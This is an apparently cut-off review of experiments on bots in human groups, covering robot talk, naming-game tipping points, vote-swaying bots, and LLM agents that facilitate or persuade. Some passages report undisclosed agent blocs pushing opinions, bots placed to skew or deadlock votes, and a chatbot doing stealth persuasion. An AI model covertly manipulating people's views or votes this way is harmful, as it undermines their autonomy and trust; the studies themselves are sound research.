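In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) measured how people in a group with a robot talked to each other. The 153 participants formed 51 groups of three, and a small humanoid robot joined each group, so one member in four was a bot. Everyone could see that it was a robot.

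The groups played 30 rounds of a game in which each player laid railway track on a tablet. A round succeeded only if all four players completed their routes. The researchers had arranged for every player, including the robot, to fail twice, so each group had awkward moments to deal with. At the end of each round, the robot behaved in one of three ways:

- **Vulnerable:** it admitted its mistakes, told personal stories or made jokes.
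- **Neutral:** it stated facts about the game, such as how many rounds the group had completed.
- **Silent:** it said nothing.

The researchers transcribed the conversations, timed each remark, and noted who made it and to whom. They also measured how far each person's share of the talking was from an equal third, and how evenly people divided their remarks between their two human teammates.

| | Vulnerable | Neutral | Silent |
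|---|---|---|---|
| Average talking time per person (seconds) | 254 | 124 | 120 |
| Inequality in talking time (0 = equal) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Inequality between human teammates (0 = equal) | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

People in groups with the vulnerable robot spoke roughly twice as much as those in either of the other conditions (*p* = 0.001 against neutral and 0.004 against silent, after adjusting for age, gender, extraversion and familiarity). The extra talk was not simply a reply to the robot, because with both the vulnerable and the neutral robot, nearly nine tenths of the time people spent addressing a particular teammate went to another human.

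Talking time also grew faster over the game with the vulnerable robot than with the neutral one, mainly because people responded more to each other. This evidence is weaker because the *p*-values were 0.03 for all talk and 0.04 for responses, among many measures, and the growth was not reliably faster than with the silent robot.

Groups shared talking time more equally with either speaking robot than with the silent one. On average, a person's share differed from an equal third by about 9 percentage points when the robot spoke and about 17 when it was silent. Only the vulnerable robot's groups divided their remarks between teammates significantly more evenly than the silent robot's groups did. The difference between the vulnerable and neutral robots' groups could have been due to chance.

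After the game, people in groups with the vulnerable robot more often described their group as positive and fun, but no more often as supportive. The experiment gives good evidence that a robot's remarks can change how much people talk to one another. It cannot show which kind of remark had this effect, because the vulnerable robot apologised, told stories and joked. It also provides little evidence about whether talking helped the groups succeed, because the game had failures built into it. The researchers did not observe the groups afterwards without the robot.

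People can also carry an AI's vocabulary into later conversations with one another. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had 97 people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, instructed to be either warm or formal. Each person then discussed the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used. On average, an utterance contained 3.00 words that the person's own version had used, compared with 2.79 words from another participant's exchange with the other version (*p* = 0.0185). The difference, about one word in every five utterances, excludes words that anyone discussing customer complaints would use.

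In the second experiment by Riedl and colleagues, 20 teams of three or four people solved a puzzle on a video call while a voice assistant played recorded messages. After the assistant used a term for one of the puzzle's main elements, the share of mentions in which the team used that term rose by about 6 percentage points. Both experiments show that people can unintentionally pick up something from an AI and bring it into a conversation with someone else, but neither shows that people treated each other better or worse as a result.

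A robot's help can also replace help from people. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot. When the robot made supportive remarks to the outsider, the outsider contributed more to the conversation, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer small verbal signs that they were listening. If the robot later left, the outsider might be worse off than before unless the insiders started giving those signs again, though the experiment did not test this.

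### Automation that replaces giving way

People also stopped taking turns to give way in a driving experiment, though the automation there was part of each person's car rather than a separate member of the group. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs drive small robotic cars over the internet. The two cars approached each other on a single-lane road, and both drivers earned more the sooner they reached the other end. Each therefore wanted the other to pull over, but they would crash if neither did. Over ten rounds, a pair could share the cost of pulling over by taking turns.

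Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment. Automatic braking stopped a car once when it came close to an obstacle, which gave the drivers time to decide who would give way. Automatic steering swerved the car off the road at the last moment, so the drivers did not make that decision themselves. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the percentage of rounds in which pairs were taking turns, with 15 pairs in each cell.

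| Equipment | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering also changed the drivers' incentives. It removed the risk of a head-on crash, so driving straight ahead paid at least as well as giving way, whatever the other driver did. Drivers with automatic steering earned more than manual drivers, about 65 cents a round compared with 56 when both could send messages. Much of the loss of turn-taking may therefore have been a sensible response to the new incentives.

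The condition with both systems is more informative, because taking turns would still have been the best strategy there. But pairs who could send messages took turns in 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% in manual driving. They also sent fewer messages. This suggests that drivers who knew they could not crash head-on gave less thought to coordinating with each other.

In a further 15 pairs, the researchers switched off automatic steering after five rounds. Drivers did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five. Shirado and colleagues see this as a lasting effect on the norm of reciprocity. Alternatively, these pairs may never have practised giving way to each other and needed more than five rounds to begin. Each driver also kept the same partner, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have treated a new driver the same way. A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal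 Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), again found that automatic steering shifted people towards self-interest. This effect outweighed the benefit of a more realistic setting, which had encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate.

### How long spillover lasts and whether it adds up

Most of this evidence covers only minutes. Harrell and Traeger's participants took about 10 to 13 minutes on average to finish the study, and the interviews about customer complaints came straight after the work with ChatGPT. Gu and colleagues conclude in their review that most known spillovers are short-term and that their size outside experiments is unclear.

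Some randomised evidence covers weeks, but it comes from conversations between one person and a chatbot. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot talked to it about personal matters every other day. People whose chatbot readily affirmed their views rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with others. The difference in satisfaction was small and self-reported, and the researchers did not measure how participants treated friends or family. It compares two kinds of chatbot, so it does not isolate the effect of using a chatbot rather than none.

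Spillover would build up in a group only if someone who meets a person who has just interacted with a bot also changed, and then treated a third person differently. In the chain experiment by Liu and colleagues, a programmed partner's generosity clearly affected the first student but hardly affected the second. If spillover from known bots weakens as quickly, one bot will have little effect beyond the next person. But many people in a group may have met bots, and they may meet each other repeatedly. Each could then lower the others' expectations a little further, or ordinary contact with cooperative people could gradually undo the effect.

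In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, some people who thought they had played with a human were randomly paired with people who thought they had played with a bot. The public data could show whether the first group became less cooperative over their ten rounds, which would test the first link in such a chain. Testing whether the effect spreads further would take an experiment in which people keep changing partners and researchers vary how many of them have met a bot.

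Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that a lasting change in individuals becomes a social norm only if people also share expectations and reinforce them in one another. They call for studies that follow people through repeated contact with AI and into their later relationships and working routines.

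## Stubborn minorities in conventions and votes

A convention, such as a greeting or the spelling of a word, lasts because each person expects the others to follow it, so it is hard for anyone to change alone. But a committed minority, a group of players who push one option whatever the others do, can sometimes change it for everyone. The critical mass is the smallest committed minority that gets the rest of the group to adopt its option. In the best-known experiment, it was about a quarter of the players, well above the 15% share of bots in the 2017 colour game.

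### The naming game

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for the critical mass with a naming game. All players see the same picture of a face throughout the session, and each round has four steps:

1. The software pairs the players at random, without telling them who their partner is.
2. Both partners type a name for the face at the same time.
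3. If the names match, each partner gains 10 cents. If not, each loses 10 cents, though nobody's total can fall below zero.
4. Each partner sees what the other typed, and the software forms new pairs.

Players earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees. Groups still settle on one name, because a name that several people already use is more likely to match the next partner's choice.

In Centola and colleagues' model, each player remembers the names that a fixed number of recent partners used and types the most frequent one. This is the player's best reply, the choice most likely to match the next partner's if that partner resembles the recent ones.

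### Why there is a threshold

Suppose everyone remembers five partners and the whole group uses the name Anna. Some players then start typing Mary in every round. An ordinary player switches to Mary only if at least three of their last five partners typed it.

If 10% of the group is committed to Mary, the chance that another player switches to Mary starts at 0.9%. The few players who switch raise Mary's share of the whole group to 10.8%, which raises the chance of switching only to 1.1%. After that, almost nothing changes. If 20% of the group is committed, the chance starts at 5.8%. The players who switch raise Mary's share to 24.6%, which raises the chance of switching to 10%, and each increase leads to a larger one.

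The table shows the percentage of ordinary players who use Mary if everyone's memory refills completely between steps, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Committed share | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 13.7 | 22.2 | 47.5 | 85.9 |

Let *p* be Mary's share of the whole group and *f* the chance that Mary then has a majority in a player's memory. With a committed share *c*, the group stops changing when *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*, or

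*c* = (*p* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

The critical mass is the largest value the right-hand side can take, because above it the group can stop changing only once everyone uses Mary. For a memory of five, the critical mass is 16.5%.

Longer memories raise the threshold. If players choose at random when two names tie, the formula gives 11% for a memory of four partners and 24.2% for a memory of 12. Centola and colleagues found the same 24.2% in simulations of large groups with a memory of 12, and about 40% with a memory of 100. A player with a short memory can easily meet several committed players in a row, so that Mary has a majority in the player's memory but not in the group. This happens less often when a player remembers 100 partners.

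The size of the group hardly affects the critical share, so the number of committed players needed grows with the group, from about five in a group of 20 to about 242 in a group of 1,000. In the simulations, the share stayed at 24.2% for groups of 1,000 to 100,000. The threshold is less sharp in small groups, partly because of chance and partly because the minority has to be a whole number of players. A group of 20, for example, can have a committed minority of 20% or 25% but nothing in between. In networks where each player meets only a few others, the simulated threshold was slightly lower but still above 20%.

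### Ten groups of people

Centola and colleagues recruited 194 people online and ran ten sessions with groups of 20 to 30. Each group first settled on a name. Once no more than two players were using anything else, confederates began typing a different name and continued until the end. The new name was a plausible choice because it had often become the convention in earlier studies.

The sessions came in five pairs, with a smaller minority in one group and a larger one in the other. All five smaller minorities failed, including the largest, at 21%. By the final round, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players in these groups were using the new name. The larger minorities all succeeded, with the new name reaching 72 to 100% of the ordinary players in groups with 25 to 27% confederates, and everyone in the group with 31%. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate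 than the one that failed.

The separation is complete (*p* = 0.01), but ten sessions are too few to locate the threshold precisely. No group had a minority between 21 and 25%. Sessions lasted about 45 rounds on average, and in simulations of that length the tipping point for small groups fell anywhere between 20 and 30%. Some of the failed minorities might also have succeeded with more time. In the model, any committed minority eventually converts everyone, though a small one would need an extremely long time.

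Centola and colleagues had estimated from earlier experiments that people remember about 12 rounds, so the model predicted the threshold in advance. Afterwards, they found that memories of 9 to 13 rounds predicted about 80% of people's choices. This is weak support for the exact length, since most people typed the same name in most rounds and many other rules would have predicted that too. Centola and colleagues also say that 25% is not a universal value.

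It is also unclear whether this experiment used bots. The supplement refers to "confederate participants" but does not specify whether people or software typed their names. Two accounts for general readers suggest that they were people. Sierra Club's *How Many People Do You Need to Change the Culture?* describes the activists as "new participants", and Sloane's university press release, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, calls them "a coalition of activists". Ten groups of at least 20 need at least 200 players, so at least some of the confederates were not among the 194 recruits. The ordinary players could not tell the confederates from anyone else, so a bot following the same script would have had the same effect on them. Still, the experiment is evidence about stubborn players in general and only indirectly about bots.

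### A minority made of bots

In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021) ran 20 sessions with 12 players each, of whom two, three or four were committed software bots (17, 25 or 33%). The players acted as a company board choosing between two products, Eta and Tao. After each round, they saw what share of the others had chosen each product. The bots first helped the group settle on one product, then switched permanently to the other. Participants knew that the study involved some deception, but not that it involved bots.

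The bots' product spread fully in 16 of the 20 sessions. In 15 of these, the switch was rapid once it began, whatever the number of bots. In three groups, the old choice kept a large majority for several rounds before collapsing, so a convention that looks stable may already be close to collapse.

The pay gave people in these groups a strong reason to adopt the bots' choice. The players shared a bonus only if all 12 chose the same product within 24 rounds, and the bonus started at £12 and shrank by 25p a round. Since the bots never changed their choice, the people could earn the bonus only by choosing the same product as the bots. In the naming game, people who keep the old name still earn money whenever they meet each other. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a minority of 17 or 25% would be enough in the naming game.

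The groups also contained more bots than the headline shares suggest. Of the 180 recruits, 32 dropped out before the game, and bots that copied the majority replaced them. People filled only 148 of the 240 places, and bots filled the other 92 (38%). The replacement bots would have slowed the change at first and sped it up once the new product had a majority.

Ye and colleagues used the data to build a model in which people tend to repeat their last choice and to follow recent trends. They used it to simulate groups of 1,000. With more than 25% committed players, the new option always took over fairly soon. With less than 19%, it never did within 50,000 rounds. Between those levels, the outcome depended on how many players were "explorers", who try the new option before it has a majority. The experiment did not test these limits with people.

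### When changing is costly or the options mean something

Both names in the naming game are worth the same. Sloane's press release describes the minority as winning even when people were paid two or three times as much to keep the established name, but in the supplement this result comes from a simulation, and no one received such payments.

The article describes the increase in committed players needed to overcome a bias towards the old name as marginal, but the formula above suggests it is large. If matching on Anna earns twice as much as matching on Mary, a player gains by switching to Mary only when Mary fills more than two thirds of their memory. For a memory of 12, the critical mass then rises from 24% to about 43%.

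People can keep a convention that all of them would be better off without. In Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, 1,020 students played in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each round, random pairs chose blue or green. Everyone started out earning more from blue, but the software switched people's preferences one by one until the whole group would have gained by moving to green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

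If *b* is the gain from choosing the preferred colour and *m* the maximum penalty, switching pays once the share of others who have switched reaches

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*m*.

When the researchers set this share at 43%, none of six groups changed. At 30%, all six changed, and at 23%, five of six did. In another condition, the players set the penalties themselves, which put the share at 40% on average, and only one of six groups changed.

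These percentages are the share of switchers at which an individual should join in, which is different from critical mass. In the naming game that share is 50%, because neither name pays more. A committed quarter can still turn the group, because by chance some players see a majority for the new name in their own memory. The experiment by Andreoni and colleagues shows that the cost of moving first can keep a group from changing even when everyone wants to change. It does not show that a stubborn minority would need 43%, because it had no committed players. Letting players state their preferred colour in a simple poll helped, and five of six groups then changed, although the share needed was still 43%.

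Group identity can stop a change from spreading. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, formed groups of 12 around the time of the 2020 US election, each with all Democrats or all Republicans. Random pairs earned money for making the same choice. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the pay for a random half of the players so that they earned more from the other option whatever their partner did.

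When the options were the symbols @ and #, the change quickly spread beyond the paid half, reaching on average 69% of the greatest possible spread. Other groups had the same payments but chose between images of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump. Each of these groups first settled on its own party's candidate. After the payments changed, the players split between the two images and kept failing to match, and the researchers found no evidence that the change spread beyond the paid half. Some paid players refused to switch, as they were free to do, so the others faced less pressure than they would have from a fully committed half. Still, if paying half a group cannot change what the rest choose, a few bots promoting the same option are unlikely to do so.

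Groups made up only of LLM agents show even larger differences between options. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran naming games with four language models from 2023 and 2024. The critical mass ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, a majority. It depended on the model and on which name the group had already adopted, because groups tended towards some names even when single agents showed no preference. With one model, groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. These figures can't be used as estimates of human thresholds. Groups that mix people and LLM agents need their own experiments, such as a 2026 description game that varied the share of agents.

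### Where the stubborn players sit

Only the number of committed players matters in the naming game, because anyone can meet anyone, but in a network it also matters who sees them. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, using a voter game with 2,520 people across 120 sessions.

Each session had 24 players, split equally between a yellow and a purple party. For four minutes, players could change how they intended to vote while watching a poll of some of the other players. A party won if it ended with more than 60% of the votes, which meant at least 15 of 24. Its members then earned 2 units each, and the other party's members earned 0.5. If neither party reached that threshold, the vote was deadlocked and everyone earned nothing. A party could therefore win only if at least three members of the other party voted for it.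 Players whose party seemed to be losing had a reason to switch, because they would earn more from a loss than from a deadlock.

In the basic version, each poll showed three players from each party. An uneven arrangement can favour one party even if every player sees six others and is seen by six others. The 12 yellow players then appear in polls 72 times. Suppose 18 polls contain four yellow players each, accounting for all 72 appearances. Three quarters of the group then see yellow ahead by four to two. The other six polls contain only purple players, so half of purple's 72 appearances are shown to just six people, who need no persuading if they already support purple. Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts to favour one party.

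They also ran sessions in which six bots, or 25% of the players, always declared and cast a vote for their own party.

| Arrangement | Average vote share of the favoured party | Sessions with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls, no bots | none favoured | 55% |
| Polls favour one party, no bots | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to favour their party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side, no bots | none favoured | 15% |
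| Bots placed symmetrically for both parties | none favoured | 0% |

The sessions without bots test the effect of placement alone. Changing who saw whom gave the favoured party 57% of the vote (95% interval 53 to 60%), and that party won more often than its opponent (*p* = 0.02, one-sided). The bots also raised their party's vote share, but the party did not win significantly more often (*p* = 0.2).

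The result with bots also combines the effect of the bots' placement with the effect of their own votes. These bots never vote against their own party, which people sometimes do, so if the 53% counts all 24 players, some of the increase would appear even if nobody reacted to the bots. Separating the two effects would require sessions in which one party has six bots in random positions, and the experiment had none.

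The bots' clearest effect was to prevent a decision. The reported percentages fit a winner in 11 of 20 sessions with balanced polls and in 7 of 40 with bots on one side, a difference that chance would rarely produce (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.006). When both parties had bots, every session ended in deadlock. The opposing party can never win over a stubborn voter, which makes it harder for that party to reach 15 votes. People who prefer deadlock to losing would vote the same way, and the researchers' analysis of the balanced sessions suggests that some of the human players already did.

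Each party therefore has a reason to use stubborn players, but everyone loses if both do.

The article's larger claims come from simulations in which Stewart and colleagues applied their model of the players' behaviour to large networks where some people are far more visible than others. When the parties were equal in size, the arrangement of ties could skew the vote by as much as 40%, and a party half the size of its rival could win a majority. These results assume that people in large networks would behave like the players in a four-minute game with 24 players.

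The researchers also measured who influences whom in real political networks and found significant imbalances between parties in six of eight European legislative chambers and in online discussions before US elections. They did not show that these imbalances changed any result. Later work places the voter game within research on majority illusions, in which a network's structure makes many people see a local majority that differs from the true one. According to *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, no known method can quickly determine for every network whether more than half of its members could be under such an illusion.

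### Helping a group or overruling it

Shirado and Christakis tested noisy bots and bots that offered to cut ties, and both kinds worked towards results that could benefit everyone in the group. Committed players in the naming game offer no such benefit, because the group does no better by agreeing on "Mary" than on "Anna". They also cannot argue for their choice and can only repeat it.

The attempt also costs the group money while it lasts. With six committed players in a group of 24, a player who keeps typing Anna fails to match about 26% of the time and earns an average of 4.8 cents a round instead of 10. If the six succeed, earnings return to 10 cents. Five committed players would probably fail, and everyone else would earn about 5.7 cents a round for as long as the five kept trying, so over a long game they would cost the group more than six who succeeded.

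Refusing to change sometimes helps a group. In the 2017 colour game, three central positions with fixed colours helped groups because the researchers had taken the colours from a known solution. In the voter game, the two parties want different results, so there is no shared solution that a stubborn bot could help them reach.

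## Bots in group discussions and opinion networks

The stubborn players in the naming game could only repeat a name, and the bots in the voter game could only declare a vote. Bots that write with a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also give reasons. A bot might shift a group's opinions by giving people arguments, by changing whom they follow and therefore whose views they see later, or by changing which posts a recommendation system picks for each user.

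As in the earlier games, a bot can change individuals without changing the group's result. For example, it may shift every member's opinion slightly but leave the majority view the same. *A new sociology of humans and machines* argues that bots can have large collective effects while hardly persuading anyone directly, because small changes can set off chain reactions. Testing that claim requires measuring a group outcome, and many of the experiments measured only individuals.

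### Adding missing arguments

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) measured a group outcome in two experiments, the first with 1,786 participants and the second with 2,611. Participants in the UK spent ten minutes in chatrooms of four or five discussing whether healthcare should use AI.

To prepare the bot, the researchers surveyed 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society and turned the answers into a list of arguments for and against. After 2, 5 and 8 minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list and randomly picked an argument that had not yet come up. The bot, named Alex, then posted "Have you considered" followed by the argument and a short explanation, without asking anyone to reply.

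The table shows how many different arguments from the list the average group used.

| Name shown beside the bot's messages | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | | 16.6 |

Groups with a bot used on average between 0.8 and 2.0 more arguments than groups without one. The first experiment had roughly 120 groups per condition and the second had 105, so the 95% margin of error on each difference is a little under one argument. The evidence for the moderator bot's effect is therefore fairly strong. The evidence is weaker for a bot that looks like an ordinary participant, which raised the number of arguments per person in the first experiment (*p* = 0.006) but not in the second (*p* = 0.859).

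The bot posted three arguments in each discussion, so people could have produced the whole gain by picking up some of its suggestions. Vuk and colleagues suggest that its messages may also have prompted new ideas, and give an example from one conversation. Counting only the arguments the bot had not mentioned would show how often this happened.

Telling people that Alex was an AI made no significant difference. With the AI label, groups averaged 0.8 fewer arguments when Alex was a moderator and 0.2 more when Alex was a participant. Averaged over both roles, the label reduced the number of arguments by 0.3, with a margin of error of about 0.6. The label could therefore have removed half of the benefit, but not all of it.

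The researchers also report that the bot had no effect on how evenly people took part, but their measure could not have detected one. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average. In any complete group these ratios average exactly 1, whether everyone writes ten comments or one person writes nearly all of them. The reported effects therefore had to be close to zero, and all are within 0.015 standard deviations of it. A measure of how far people's shares differ from equal, like the one Traeger and colleagues used for conversation in groups with a robot, would show whether the bot had an effect.

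People did not enjoy the wider discussion more, and in the second experiment, groups with any version of the bot gave lower ratings for everyone's opportunity to contribute. Groups with three of the four versions also felt that the discussion represented people's views less well, by 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. The first experiment showed no drop in perceived opportunity and a weaker drop in perceived representation. Vuk and colleagues propose that the bot's suggestions, which did not always fit the current exchange, interrupted people who already had too little time.

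### From a fuller discussion to a better decision

A group may hear more arguments and still choose badly. Researchers test this with a hidden profile task, in which everyone knows certain facts and each member also knows some that nobody else does. The best option is apparent only when members pool what they know, but groups tend to spend their time discussing the facts everyone already knew.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Each group had a GPT-4o facilitator, a human facilitator, a single message urging members to share information, or no help. The GPT-4o facilitator increased how much information people shared, mainly by drawing out the least active members, but neither it nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

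A later experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), did find that groups made better decisions with an LLM. Each group had to pick the best candidate. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With an LLM, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the figure was the same whether the LLM worked at the individual or group level.

The gain of 24 percentage points has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the true benefit could be slight or very large. A slight benefit would be easy to miss in the 2025 experiment, which had about 70 groups per condition, so the two results may not conflict. The tasks also differed, and the facilitators may have too. Both experiments used the group as the unit of analysis, and one bot's conduct could be judged by whether its group chose correctly.

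### Outnumbered by agents

Bots that argue for a position, rather than facilitate discussion, have had mixed success. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024) ran six-player games in which players held private text conversations about which diet best balances nutrition and the climate. In 17 mixed games, three of the players were LLM agents, and the human players weren't told. People changed their opinion after 4 of 134 conversations with an agent (3%), compared with 32 of 250 conversations in human-only games (13%). The agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old, so the result is better evidence about early models than about current ones.

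Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, tested agents as a bloc. Each of 127 people joined a chat with three GPT-4o agents. Bots made up 75% of each group, so the experiment is evidence about artificial majorities, not about a few bots in a human group. It also measured only individual change, since each group contained just one person.

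Each person discussed a value question, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". They marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of four rounds of messages. In one condition, all three agents opposed the person's first answer. In another, one agent opposed it and two supported it throughout. In the last, one agent opposed it and two supported it at first, but the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

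On value questions, the conditions did not differ. On factual statements, the researchers' published model implies these average distances from the first answer, in points:

| Agents' positions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three oppose | 21 | 29 | 35 | 39 |
| One opposes, two support | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| One opposes, then two, then three | 11 | 15 | 20 | 24 |

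Opinions moved fastest when people faced a unanimous majority, and moved less and more slowly when there was a lone dissenter. The difference between these two conditions was statistically reliable only in the last two rounds. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Lee and Lee's short workshop paper on the same experiment, describes the effect in the lone-dissenter condition as the smallest. In the full paper's estimates, that effect is in the middle, though not reliably larger than the effect in the condition where agents changed sides.

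The bottom two rows also show how noisy the results are. These conditions were identical for the first two rounds, with one opponent and two supporters, yet people's opinions moved 7 or 8 points more in one than in the other. That difference can only be due to chance, and it is as large as the difference between the majority and the lone dissenter in round 2.

The distances in the table count any movement, including movement away from the agents. When direction is taken into account, three opponents no longer had a larger effect than one. The same model estimates that people facing three opponents moved an average of 12 points towards the agents' side over the four rounds, and people facing one moved 13. A unanimous group apparently made some people shift a lot towards it and pushed others further into their own view. In written answers, some participants found the agreement reassuring, while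 one thought it "looked coordinated or scripted". More people crossed to the other side at some point with three opponents (46%) than with one (26%), but the rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions (*p* = 0.139).

Lee and Lee had no condition with three human opponents, so they cannot say whether people resist a bloc of agents more than a bloc of people. They also had no condition without agents, and some people would probably have revised a guess about koalas anyway after being asked about it five times.

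### An accurate bot among peers

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) placed a bot's message beside messages from real people and then let participants choose whom to follow. The experiment covers two of the routes. It ran in late 2024, around the US presidential election, with 1,265 people in live batches of 10 to 28.

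Each batch went through three rounds on one topic, such as immigration or inflation. A round had three stages:

1. Everyone rated how far they believed a political statement, on a five-point scale, and wrote a short reason. The statement was either true or false, but people did not know which.
2. Each person saw three other entries and rated the statement again. In the control condition, all three came from people in the batch. In the treatment condition, two did and a bot wrote the third.
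3. Each person saw six entries, including the three from the previous stage, and chose three authors to follow. Those authors were then more likely to appear in the next round.

Every treated participant had their own bot, which nobody else saw. A program used the person's demographic details and answers to a personality questionnaire to predict which news outlets they would prefer and which style of argument would suit them: stressing trustworthy sources, showing empathy, or stressing evidence. It then searched more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets, from Fox News to MSNBC, for material on the statement. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, summarised the results and rewrote the summary in the first person, in at most four sentences. The researchers told the model whether the statement was true, so the bot always argued for the correct answer.

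People in the treatment condition moved 0.35 points towards the truth between their two ratings, compared with 0.10 in the control condition. The difference is equivalent to one extra person in four moving one step towards the truth on the scale. Proma and colleagues treat participants as independent, although everyone in a batch judged the same statements. Even with a correlation of 0.3 between people in the same batch, though, the effect would be about four standard errors from zero.

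Unlike the peer it replaced, the bot was always right, cited news reports, and adapted its style to the reader. No condition had an accurate bot without personalisation or a well-informed human who cited sources, so the experiment cannot show that personalisation mattered. The choice of sources may have mattered, because within the treatment condition people moved further when the bot cited outlets with different political leanings than when all its sources leaned the same way.

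This is an individual outcome, although the paper's title refers to networks. In each round, people saw the entries their peers had written before reading anything from a bot. One person's change of mind therefore could not affect another person until the next round, which had a new statement.

Messages like these may also work less well outside an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that people used for ordinary purposes argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other people who had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. That field experiment involved one person and one chatbot at a time, but it suggests that an argument's effect depends heavily on how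 often it comes up and how directly it is made.

### Changing whom people follow

A bot that persuades someone has a larger effect if that person later listens to it again, or to people who agree with it. In Proma and colleagues' experiment, 70.2% of treated participants followed the bot at least once, and 54.4% of those followed it in all three rounds.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people had to follow three of the six authors in each round. Someone choosing at random would have followed the bot at least once in three rounds 87.5% of the time. About 38% of all treated participants followed the bot every time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, while 30% never did, so some people evidently liked the bot and others avoided it. Those who followed it every time may have done so partly out of inertia, because the software kept their earlier choices in place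 until they changed them. Overall, people followed the bot in somewhere between 49% and 60% of rounds, and control participants followed their most accurate peer about as often.

Proma and colleagues also report that treated participants chose more accurate humans to follow. The researchers scored each followed author's first rating from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate). To make the comparison fair, they left out the most accurate author each participant followed, which was always the bot for anyone who followed it. The average score of the remaining authors was 1.55 in the treatment condition and 2.02 in the control condition.

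The calculation drops the bot from a treated participant's average but the best human from a control participant's, which makes treated participants appear to have better taste in humans. Suppose a control participant follows three humans who score 0, 2 and 4, where lower is better. Dropping the best leaves an average of 3. If a treated participant follows the bot and any two of the same three humans, dropping the bot leaves an average of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the pair, or 2 over all pairs.

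How much of the reported gap comes from the calculation itself depends on how the ratings were spread. If they were spread evenly over the scale and everyone chose at random, the calculation alone would produce a gap of about 0.3, compared with the reported 0.46. People in the treatment condition may have turned towards peers who agreed with the bot, but this measure greatly exaggerates any such shift and may account for most of the gap. Averaging over all the humans each person followed would be a fairer measure.

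*People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (2014) provides better evidence that a bot can influence people's choice of contacts, using the more direct method of recommending them. The bot posted its recommendations on a live social site one night in November 2011. Of the 361 users who added a contact in the next 36 hours, 52% added the one it had suggested. Suggestions that the researchers had matched to the user worked at least twice as well as random ones. The 52% excludes users who received a recommendation but added nobody, and the researchers did not measure whether the new contacts changed anyone's opinions.

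### The same bot arguing for something false

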